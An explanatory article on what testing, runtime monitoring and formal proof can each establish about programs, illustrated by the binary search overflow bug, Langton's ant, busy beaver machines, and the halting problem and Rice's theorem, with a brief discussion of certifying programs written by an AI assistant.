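# Unpredictable software, and what testing, monitoring and proof can each establish about it

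## Programs, properties and three ways of checking them

Software verification is the branch of computer science concerned with establishing that a program does what its developers want. A program's text, its input and the machine it runs on determine what it will do, but reading the text may not reveal it. A few lines of code can run for billions of steps on inputs that nobody had in mind, and some questions about what programs will do are *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm can answer them for every program. People therefore gain confidence in programs in more limited ways, by testing them, monitoring them in use or proving something about them. Computer security specialists have studied the difference between monitoring a program and proving something about it since the 1970s, and the same difference now matters in the dispute over how people can oversee advanced AI systems.

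### Traces, properties and specifications

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer. Its input is the data it receives from a user, a file, a sensor or another program. At each moment of a run, the program's state consists of the current values of its variables and its place in the instructions. As it moves from state to state, it performs actions such as reading memory, sending a message or returning a result. The sequence of actions in one run is called a *trace*. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) treats a run as a possibly infinite sequence, which suits programs that should never finish, such as a power station's controller, although an observer can only see a finite beginning of such a run.

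A *property* is a condition that one run of a program, or the program in all its runs, either meets or breaks. If a program breaks the property "the program never reads outside its array", the violation shows at a definite step. But watching a program for a finite time can never show that it breaks the property "the program eventually answers". A *specification* is an exact written statement of the properties a program is supposed to have. Gaps in a specification can be easy to miss. For example, a specification for a program that searches a sorted list might read "return the position of the value, or a negative number if the value is absent." This leaves open how long the list may be, and the example below depends on that gap.

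*Testing* examines some of a program's runs, by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results before anyone relies on it. *Monitoring* examines the current run, by observing the program while it is in use. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, and say it does not normally interfere with the program. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that other authors take monitoring to imply some interaction with the system. In the broad sense, monitoring includes both monitors that can stop the run and monitors that cannot.

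*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a model of a program meets a specification on every input covered. The proof applies to all runs of the model, before any of them happens. Leucker and Schallhart point out that a proof about the real implementation is often intractable, so the verdict applies to a model, and the implementation may behave slightly differently. A monitor needs no model and can check a library whose source code is unavailable, but its results apply only to the run it observes.

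### Sound checks, false alarms and misses

A check by any method can reject something that meets the property, which is a *false alarm*, or pass something that breaks it, which is a *miss*. A *sound check* has no misses, though it may raise false alarms. Many sound program analysers do so for a reason given in *In Defense of Soundiness*. To stay tractable, they cover all the program's possible behaviours plus some that never occur, and a violation they report may be in one that never occurs.

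A check can be sound, meaning that it misses no violations, and still be useless. Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, gives the example in Communications of the ACM of a bank that stops all credit card fraud by refusing every transaction. The check is sound, but it tells the bank nothing about any customer because the verdict is always the same. A program checker that rejects every program is sound and useless in the same way. A sound check is useful only if it also accepts a good share of the cases that should pass. Meyer measures this by *precision*, the proportion of rejected cases that are real violations. If five warnings out of fifty are real, precision is 10%. He thinks that misses generally do more damage than false alarms, but adds that false alarms make a tool useless in practice because programmers stop reading its output.

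He also observes that neither word has a meaning until someone decides what counts as a violation. Suppose an analyser wrongly labels some code as unreachable. In a tool that warns about untidy programs, this is a false alarm and wastes a minute of a programmer's time. In a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake is a miss, and the compiler removes code the program needs.

A set of tests is not a sound check on the whole program, because a program that fails only on inputs outside the set still passes. A correct proof is sound for the model and specification it uses. One of the most familiar algorithms in computing shows how much that distinction can matter.

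### One bug, three methods

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. An array of a billion elements takes about thirty comparisons. The idea is simple, but the details are hard to get right. Dasdan (2026) recounts in *Binary Search Variants* that Jon Bentley, author of the textbook *Programming Pearls*, set the algorithm as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs. Roughly 90% of them still had bugs in their code after thirty minutes of testing and fixing it.

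Bentley's own version had one too. In June 2006 the software engineer Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the program Bentley had proved correct and then tested in his 1986 book contained an error that had escaped notice for two decades. Bloch had written the version in Java's standard library, and his contained the same error, which had been there for about nine years. The fault lies in one line:

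`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Here `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part of the array still under search. In ordinary arithmetic the line gives their average, rounded down. But a Java `int` occupies 32 bits and cannot exceed 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, and half of a negative number is still negative. In an array of n elements the positions run from 0 to n − 1, so the sum can reach 2n − 2, which passes the limit once n is greater than 2^30, a little over a billion. (Bloch puts the threshold at 2^30 elements or more; strictly it takes one element beyond 2^30.)

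A May 2004 report in Java's public bug database (OpenJDK, 2004) includes a program that triggers the error. The program creates an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all zero except for a 1 in the last place, and searches for the 1. During the search, `high` stays at 1,099,999,999 and `low` increases after each comparison.

| Step | low | low + high | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
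| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999 (too large) | −1,064,671,149 |

Five steps go as they should. The sixth sum is too large for 32 bits, and the program tries to read the array at position −1,064,671,149, which is the number in the error message that the user sent in. (The library code in the report halved the sum with a bit shift, which rounds negative numbers down.)

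**Testing.** Programmers ran this code for years without trouble because it gives the right answer for any array of ordinary size. Bloch writes that an array of a billion elements was inconceivable in the 1980s. The fault is awkward to test for even when it is known. The test written for it, *Big.java* (Buchholz 2006), is still part of version 25 of OpenJDK and includes a comment that a proper test needs too much memory. It uses arrays of 1,071 elements unless someone requests the full version, which uses up to 25 gigabytes. With the smaller arrays, the largest possible sum is 2,140, so the default test would pass even if the old line were restored.

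Dasdan ran 9,566 tests on binary search programs in Python. No number of such tests could make the midpoint calculation overflow, because Python's integers grow to whatever size they need. The tests are good evidence about other mistakes, such as a wrong loop condition or a mishandled empty array.

**Monitoring.** Java's runtime system checks every array index against the array's bounds before using it. This check is a small monitor that can stop the program, and it has no misses or false alarms for the property "no read outside the array". At step 6 it stopped the search and raised an error. Bloch describes the outcome in C, which has no such check, as an index out of bounds "with unpredictable results". Java's check is worth having because it turned possible corruption into a clean failure, but the user still did not get the position of the 1, which was in the array.

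A monitor can also check for conditions that lead to errors. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposes writing down the assumptions behind a program's safety argument and checking them, where possible, while the program runs. For binary search, the assumption would be that the array has at most 2^30 elements, and the program would check the length at the start and not search a longer array. This only works if someone has identified the assumption, and hardly anyone identified this one for two decades.

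**Formal verification.** Bentley's proof shows how a proof can pass faulty code. A tutorial for a verification tool for C programs, Marché and Moy (2010), in *Jessie Plugin Tutorial*, makes it possible to see the mechanism. The tool turns a program into a list of mathematical conditions and hands them to automatic provers. Marché and Moy first instruct it to treat integers as ideal ones, without any upper limit. They require the caller to supply a valid array, and add an *invariant*, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point: at the start of each round, `low` is at least 0 and `high` at most n − 1. They also supply a lemma:

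if x ≤ y, then x ≤ (x + y)/2 ≤ y.

The provers then establish every condition, including that each read falls inside the array, a condition the Java version violated at step 6. The proof is valid, though it relies on a lemma that is true of ideal integers but not of 32-bit sums that wrap round.

Marché and Moy then remove the instruction, so that integers have the machine's limits. This adds ten conditions, and the provers establish all of them except the condition that the sum of `low` and `high` does not overflow. Marché and Moy find this without needing an array of a billion elements.

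An unproved condition is not necessarily a bug, since the prover may have failed to find a proof. An example file for a Haskell library, Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, confirms that there is a bug with a tool that looks for counterexamples. The tool returns `low` = 2,147,475,457 and `high` = 2,147,483,645, for which the 32-bit midpoint is −4,097.

Marché and Moy mention two ways to fix the program. The first is to change the specification to allow only arrays whose length is at most half the largest integer, which makes the old line correct. The solver's counterexample then describes a search that can never happen, and a warning about the line would be a false alarm. The second is to change the line to `low + (high - low) / 2`, which has the same value in ordinary arithmetic but never computes the large sum. They choose the second, and the provers then establish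 every condition.

A proof accounts for the machine's limits only if someone includes them. Dasdan adds an assertion that the midpoint calculation stays within 32 bits. Users of Gobra, a verifier for the language Go, have to switch on its overflow check, according to the Viper Project's *Overflow Checking*. *Automated Verification of Integer Overflow* (2019) reports that most verification systems did not handle overflow at all, and that a prototype that did found real overflow bugs in benchmark programs that counted as verified. Bentley himself said in 1983 that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", with word overflow among the things it left open, according to a separate article by Meyer in Communications of the ACM.

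Bloch concludes that a program has to be tested as well as proved correct. His case supports a slightly different conclusion, because Bentley had done both. Bentley's proof assumed that the sum would always fit in an integer, and his tests used arrays too small to show otherwise. A second method helps when it doesn't share the mistaken assumption of the first. The line Bloch recommended for C had a similar problem, and he had to revise it in 2008 after a reader pointed out that the language standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined.

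Whether a machine can surprise its maker is an older question. Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, published in 1843 with her translation of a memoir on Charles Babbage's projected Analytical Engine, wrote that the engine could originate nothing and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough or had calculated in a hurry. He argued that people who think otherwise assume that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar to turn a point about originating into one about surprise, which seems fair to Lovelace. But surprise is the practical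 problem for anyone who has to rely on a program, and Turing's explanation fits the overflow well, because the overflow followed from one line of code and the rules of 32-bit addition, both familiar to every programmer who had copied the line.

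## Why short programs surprise their authors

The overflow in binary search happened in the same way every time the program ran on the same array, so it had nothing to do with chance. People call programs unpredictable for several reasons, which are easy to confuse.

A program can be unpredictable in four ways. It may depend on chance, such as electrical noise or which of two messages arrives first, so that two runs on the same input differ. It may follow fixed rules but take too many steps for anyone to work through. It may behave one way for a very long time and then change. Or known mathematics may be unable to settle what it will do. Only the first makes a program random. The other three can occur in a *deterministic* program, which does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state. Every program described below is deterministic.

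### Changes after a long stretch

Langton's ant, named after the computer scientist Christopher Langton, is a program that moves a marker, the ant, around an endless grid of black and white squares. *Langton's Ant from the Ant's referential* (2017) gives its two rules. The ant turns 90° right on a white square and 90° left on a black one. Either way, it then flips the colour of the square and moves one square forward.

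Suppose every square starts white. The ant's first four steps take it round a block of four squares, turning each one black, and back to where it began, so the fifth step is the first to use the rule for black squares. For a few hundred steps the pattern stays simple and often symmetric. Then an irregular patch of black and white grows, and the ant's path looks random until about step 10,000. After that the ant repeats the same 104 steps for ever, moving further along one diagonal each time. Researchers call this pattern a highway. *How fast does Langton's ant move?* (Boon, 2000) puts the change at step 9,977.

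Neither 104 nor 9,977 appears in the rules. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant could find its long-run path only by simulating it step by step. For the all-white grid, that simulation amounts to a proof that the highway continues forever. Once the ant has completed the 104 steps and has the same surroundings, with only white squares ahead, the next round must go the same way. *Explaining Emergence* therefore goes too far, for this grid, in calling the highway an observation that nobody can prove. The open question is whether the ant builds a highway from every grid with a finite number of black squares. It has done so from every such grid anyone has tried. But *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, shows that the ant can compute any Boolean circuit (a fixed combination of "and", "or" and "not") if someone arranges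 the squares suitably, and that some questions about the ant are undecidable.

Small changes to the rules make the wait much longer. *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight* (2018) covers versions in which the ant goes straight at every Nth step. With N = 41, it wanders for 280,085,922 steps before it starts a highway that repeats every 82 steps. With N = 6, no highway appeared in 10^13 steps. Someone who had stopped the N = 41 version after 280 million steps would have reported that it never settles down, and the N = 6 version may or may not settle down if it runs for longer.

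The ant goes from disorder to order. A program can also follow a regular pattern for a long time and then break it. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya considered the statement that, up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeats count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) A program of five lines can look for an exception:

```
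tally, n = 1, 1
while n == 1 or tally <= 0:
    n = n + 1
    tally = tally + (1 if prime_factors(n) % 2 == 0 else -1)
print(n)
```

The function `prime_factors` counts the prime factors of a number. The tally is the count of numbers with an even number of prime factors minus the count with an odd number. It starts at 1 because the number 1 has zero prime factors, and zero is even. For the numbers from 1 to 10, the tally is 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0. It returns to zero a few more times, up to 586, and then stays below zero for more than 906 million numbers. At n = 906,150,257 it reaches 1, and the program prints that number and stops.

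C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that Pólya's statement is false, which shows that the program must stop. Yet someone who watched only the first 900 million rounds could reasonably have expected it to run forever. Binary search has a similar history, except that the surprise depended on the length of the array rather than the running time.

### The busy beaver function

How long can a program of a given size run before it stops? The mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into an exact question in 1962, using Turing machines, which are Alan Turing's simplified model of a computer. The machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. The program is a table with a row for each state and a column for each symbol, and each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and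 the state to enter next. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, print this example with five states:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, go to B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, go to D |
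| E | stop | write 0, left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. It stops the first time it reads a 0 in state E, at step 47,176,870, though nothing in the ten entries suggests a number that large.

The *busy beaver function* S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine of this kind can take before stopping when it starts on a tape of zeros. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm could also be used to determine whether any given machine stops, which is undecidable. Mathematicians have nevertheless found the first five values.

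| States | Possible machines | Maximum steps, S(n) | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | Radó |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | Radó |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 | Shen Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 | Allen Brady |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 | The bbchallenge collaboration |

Experts misjudged which cases could be solved. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Brady, who solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

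Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine above in 1989, which showed that S(5) is at least 47,176,870. Proving that S(5) equals this number required showing that every other five-state machine either stops no later than this one or never stops. Tristan Stérin set up the online project bbchallenge.org in 2022 to do this. Most of its contributors had no academic post.

The contributors first reduced the number of machines to check. The enumeration starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, then creates a new machine for each way of filling that entry in. It never fills in entries that a machine doesn't use, and it skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. This reduces nearly 17 trillion machines to 181,385,789. The contributors then wrote *deciders*, algorithms that each settle whether the machines in a large family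 ever stop. Most deciders use the same idea as the sound program analysers described earlier. They look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains none in which the machine stops, and has no step leading out of it. If a decider finds such a set, the machine runs for ever.

The deciders failed on thirteen machines, each of which needed its own proof. One of them, "Skelet #1", enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A computer simulating a billion steps a second would need about 10^35 years to reach that point, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

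Brady finished his four-state proof by reading through printouts of the remaining machines until he was satisfied that none of them would stop. The five-state proof requires far less trust from the reader. A contributor known as mxdys wrote it in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). Coq also enumerates the machines, so the check confirms that none was left out. The full check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Blanchard and colleagues explain that a reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only the 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

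With six states, the numbers become too large to write out. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page on the bbchallenge community's wiki, gives the best lower bound so far, from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025:

S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below it, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The rightmost part of the bound is a tower of slightly more than eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. The best bound had 16 digits in 1990 and about 36,500 in 2010.

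No computer ran the record machine for that many steps. Researchers instead find rules that each replace an enormous number of steps with a single calculation, prove the rules correct and apply them. This gives an exact account of the run, so a run can be far too long to carry out and still be predictable to someone who finds the right rules.

### Programs that known mathematics does not settle

Finding S(6) requires determining which six-state machines stop. Brubaker explains in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that if you cannot tell whether one machine stops, you cannot know whether your list of stopping machines is complete. According to BusyBeaverWiki, 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. One of them is Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024.

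Antihydra's behaviour comes down to simple arithmetic on two numbers, a and b. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give exact rules, which are equivalent to these:

- If b is even, add 2 to a and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is at least 1, subtract 1 from a and replace b with (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, stop.

The machine starts with a = 0 and b = 4. The pairs that follow are (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56) and (9, 86). It stops only if odd values of b bring a down to zero and one more odd value follows. For that to happen, the odd values so far must at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

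If odd and even values of b came up like heads and tails, a would grow by half a unit per round on average. This matches a simulation recorded by BusyBeaverWiki, in which a was above 2^37 after 2^38 rounds (about 275 billion). Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever stops at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. Few people, if any, expect it to stop, but there seems to be no proof that it runs forever. The estimate depends on an unproved assumption, because b follows a fixed rule rather than chance. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad model of this kind can give a 100% chance of stopping for a machine that provably never stops.

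Researchers call a machine like this a *Cryptid*, meaning that whether it stops depends on a hard, unsolved mathematical problem. Antihydra's rules resemble the Collatz problem, an unsolved question about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Dos Santos and colleagues used a system built on Google's Gemini models to reduce eleven more six-state machines to arithmetic of this kind, with proofs that the proof assistant Lean checked. They class the eleven as Cryptids only provisionally, until the busy beaver community accepts them.

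New mathematics might one day settle whether Antihydra halts. For some slightly larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), are certain to be insufficient if they are consistent. For example, a programmer can write a machine that goes through all possible proofs from ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever. But nobody can then prove this from ZF, because the proof would also establish that ZF is consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible from within ZF.

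Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit small machine for which the ZF axioms of set theory can't determine whether it halts. It has 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists smaller machines with 748 states later in 2016, 643 in 2024 and 432 in August 2025. Four new records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, and the smallest known machine now has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it, and the entry links to a formal proof in Rocq (formerly Coq). Adding the axiom of choice, which many mathematicians count as standard, doesn't change the number.

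The threshold is somewhere from 6 to 215 states. Scott Aaronson had conjectured that it is at most 20. After the six-state record of 2025, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he had no idea where it lies but ought to lower his guess.

### Shortcuts and coarse predictions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram claims that many programs with simple rules and complicated behaviour are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method of predicting what they will do takes substantially less work than running them step by step. He extends the claim to nature, and suggests that it explains why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. Some computations provably have no shortcut, but complicated behaviour is weak evidence that a particular program has none. For example, researchers found a shortcut for the record six-state machine, which would look hopeless to anyone who tried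 to run it.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld raised a different objection. They accepted that some systems are irreducible in detail, but asked whether anyone could still predict their coarse features. They worked with cellular automata, rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In Wolfram's rule 110, a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if its right-hand neighbour is black. This rule can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

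Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced groups of cells in a cellular automaton with single cells and looked for a new rule for the coarser row. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) requires that simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule give the same result as running the original rule and simplifying the final row. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including ones he considered irreducible. Rule 110 turned into a much simpler, predictable system.

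Physicists can predict coarse features of a gas without tracking each molecule. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, though the room's temperature is still easy to predict. Langton's ant also has a predictable coarse feature. Its path is unbounded from every starting grid, which mathematicians proved without simulating each one.

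The objection shows that some aspects of irreducible systems can be predicted, but how much this helps with software depends on the question. An engineer may well predict roughly how much memory a program will use without following every step. But whether the program ever reads outside its array can depend on one step in billions, and a description that leaves out small details may leave out that step.

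### The number of states

Most surprises in everyday programming come from the number of states that even a small program can be in, and don't require Cryptids or irreducibility. One kilobyte of memory is 1,024 bytes, or 8,192 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so it has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A deterministic program confined to that kilobyte, with no further input, must stop or return to an earlier state within that many steps, and if it returns to one it will loop for ever. Running it for that many steps would therefore show what it does, but nobody could wait that long.

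A program can have too many possible states to check even if it stores far less than a kilobyte of data. Thirty on-off settings have more than a billion combinations. The variables `low` and `high` in binary search together occupy 64 bits, and a computer that tested a billion combinations a second would need about 585 years to check them all.

Programmers cope by treating large groups of states as alike, and they are often right. But the states they have seen may all come from a small part of the possible range. Just under half of all the pairs of non-negative values that `low` and `high` can hold have a sum too large for a signed 32-bit integer, and the program never comes close to those pairs when it runs on ordinary arrays.

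## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

The bbchallenge contributors determined which five-state machines halt by using a collection of deciders and separate proofs for the last thirteen. No single algorithm can determine this for every Turing machine, and the proof takes only a few lines. The proof extends to many other questions about programs, including whether a program will ever do something its users have forbidden.

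### No algorithm decides halting

The *halting problem* is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose that someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that solves it. The function always returns an answer, which is true if program p stops on input x and false if p runs forever. A program's text is data, so a program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. Anyone who has `halts` can therefore write this program and run it on itself:

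```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop_forever()
    else:
        stop()
```

If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns true, `contrary` loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns false, `contrary` stops at once, so the answer is wrong again. So nobody can write a `halts` that is right about every program and input. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so faster computers and cleverer methods make no difference. It also shows how to turn any attempt at `halts` into a specific program on which that attempt fails.

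Each program still either stops on a given input or doesn't. In a 1965 letter, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a short version of the proof and concluded that no halting test exists. A critic quoted in egdaylight's post about the letter replied that the test does exist as a mathematical function, and that Strachey should have concluded that no program computes it.

Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the paper never mentions halting. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no algorithm can determine whether any given program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the argument about halting in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 book. The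 two problems are almost the same, since a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops. Turing's version is closer to what most users want to know, which is whether a program will ever do a particular thing.

Some programs that run forever are easy to recognise because they return to an earlier state. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the difficulty comes entirely from programs that run forever without repeating a state. If Antihydra never stops, it is one of these, because its number b keeps growing.

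### From stopping to doing

To apply the result to behaviour, take any program p and input x and build a new program around them:

```
def suspect():
    simulate(p, x)
    do_forbidden_thing()
```

The function `simulate` runs p on x in isolation, so nothing that p does has any effect outside. If p stops on x, `suspect` goes on to its last line and does the forbidden thing, such as deleting a file or sending out a password. If p runs forever, `suspect` never reaches that line and is safe. The forbidden call is visible in the code, so the only uncertainty is whether the program reaches it. A checker that was right about every program of this form would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction*.

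In his doctoral dissertation of 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. *Rice's theorem* applies to any property of programs that meets two conditions:

- The property depends only on what a program computes. If two programs stop on the same inputs and return the same outputs, either both have the property or neither does.
- At least one program has the property and at least one lacks it.

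No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof is another reduction. Suppose that an algorithm does decide the property, and consider a program that never stops on any input. Assume that this program lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property, which the same algorithm decides with its answers reversed.) Some other program, b, has the property. Given any p and x, build a program t that does the following with an input y:

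1. Simulate p on x and throw the result away.
2. Run b on y and return whatever b returns.

If p stops on x, then t computes exactly what b computes, so t has the property. If p never stops on x, then t never stops on any input, so t lacks the property. The algorithm's answer about t would therefore reveal whether p stops on x without anyone running t, and no algorithm can determine that for every p and x.

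One property of this kind is returning the right answer for every sorted array. So no tool can determine, for every possible search program, whether it is correct, even with a perfect specification. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a division, and a tool can check those by reading the text. It doesn't cover running time either, since two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds. Strictly, it also leaves out actions during a run, such as reading outside an array, but a reduction like the one for `suspect` shows that no tool can detect those in every program. A similar argument shows that no program can recognise every computer virus.

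### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

For some undecidable questions, a procedure can identify every program for which the answer is yes, but not every program for which it is no. A procedure *confirms* a group of programs if it eventually answers yes for every program in the group and never answers yes for a program outside it. It may run forever on programs outside the group. For example, running a program and watching for X confirms the programs that break the rule "never do X", because a program that will ever do X will be seen doing it if it runs for long enough.

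No procedure can confirm every program that keeps the rule without also confirming some that break it. Suppose one could. To find out whether p stops on x, you could build `suspect`, which runs p on x and then breaks the rule. You would then simulate p on x while applying the procedure to `suspect`. If p stops, the simulation will show it. If p never stops, `suspect` keeps the rule and the procedure will eventually confirm it. One of these must happen, so you would have an algorithm for the halting problem, and none exists.

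Requiring proofs doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a checker accepts a program only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof of safety. A computer could go through all possible proofs one by one and eventually confirm every program that has an acceptable proof. But no procedure can confirm every safe program, so some safe programs have no proof that the checker would accept.

The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares three rules in this way. It considers a gatekeeper that vets programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper can read each program and run it for any length of time, and the programs have unlimited time and memory.

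| Rule | What the program must do | Can a procedure confirm all violations? | Can a procedure confirm all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Publish the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1 | No | No |
| Response | Eventually answer every input | No | No |

Waiting can't confirm a violation of response, as explained earlier. Compliance can't be confirmed either, because there are infinitely many inputs. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that, on input n, simulates p on x for n steps. If p has stopped by then, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it returns 0. If p stops at step 5,000,000, the program answers every input below 5,000,000 and no others, so a tester who tried the first million inputs would find nothing wrong. If p never stops, the program answers every input.

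Some confidentiality leaks are easy to confirm, such as when one run publishes a 0 where the other publishes a 1. A leak is harder to confirm when one run has published a value and the other has published nothing so far. The other run may be slow, or it may never publish anything, and only the second would be a leak. The result therefore depends on how a leak is defined. If the rule forbade only different values in the same place, running the program with each value of the secret would confirm every violation, just as running a program confirms every safety violation.

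Pérez-Acle also proves that, for any rule on visible behaviour, a procedure can confirm every program in a group only if, for each one, some finite record of what it does is enough to place it there for good. Any such rule either permits or forbids a program that never does anything visible. No procedure can confirm every program in whichever group that program falls into, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act. For people who write rules, this means that running a program can confirm that it "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never acts without permission".

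A safe program can be short and easy to read and still be impossible for anyone to certify at present. Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim that every even number from 4 onwards is the sum of two primes:

```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
do_forbidden_thing()
```

The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle ran a test for a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and found no violation. The same test found a violation at step 1,001 in a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million.

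He adds that the Collatz problem would work equally well, which isn't quite right. A Collatz sequence that never reaches 1 could enter another loop, which a program could detect, or grow without bound, which no finite run would show.

### Random programs and hostile ones

The proofs show only that every method fails on some programs. To see how often this happens with ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs run on a simple machine whose instructions include copying, counting, jumping, publishing a value and performing the forbidden operation. He ran each program for a limited number of steps, from 4 to 4,096, and passed it if nothing had gone wrong by then.

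Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation almost immediately. Half of them had done so by somewhere between step 2 and step 6, depending on length. The test therefore missed very few once it ran for long enough:

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | None at length 4, rising to 30.2% at length 24 |
| 16 | Up to 2.9% |
| 32 | Up to 0.2% |
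| 64 | Two programs in all |
| 128 or more | None |

The confidentiality test made a different kind of error, which running it longer didn't remove. However long the test ran beyond 64 steps, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs wrongly rejected at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. Each published the same endless sequence in both of its runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

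He concludes that a program is likely to defeat a long test only if someone designs it to. The figures support this for short random programs, though they probably make the test look somewhat better than it is. He counted errors only in programs whose true behavior he could establish, for example because they stopped or returned to an earlier state. This left out the unresolved programs, where very late violations are most likely to be.

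Random programs are also a poor guide to the programs that people write. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* gives an algorithm that, for one type of Turing machine, settles halting for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. It works because nearly all random programs for that machine run the head off the end of the tape, which nobody would write a program to do on purpose. The Goldbach program shows that even an author who isn't hostile can accidentally make it hard to settle whether a program halts, by writing it to search for something that may not exist.

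### Time limits

Most real programs have a limited time to run. If the rule covers only the first T steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for T steps, though for response the rule must also name a finite list of inputs. Could a checker get the answer much faster by reading the program's text?

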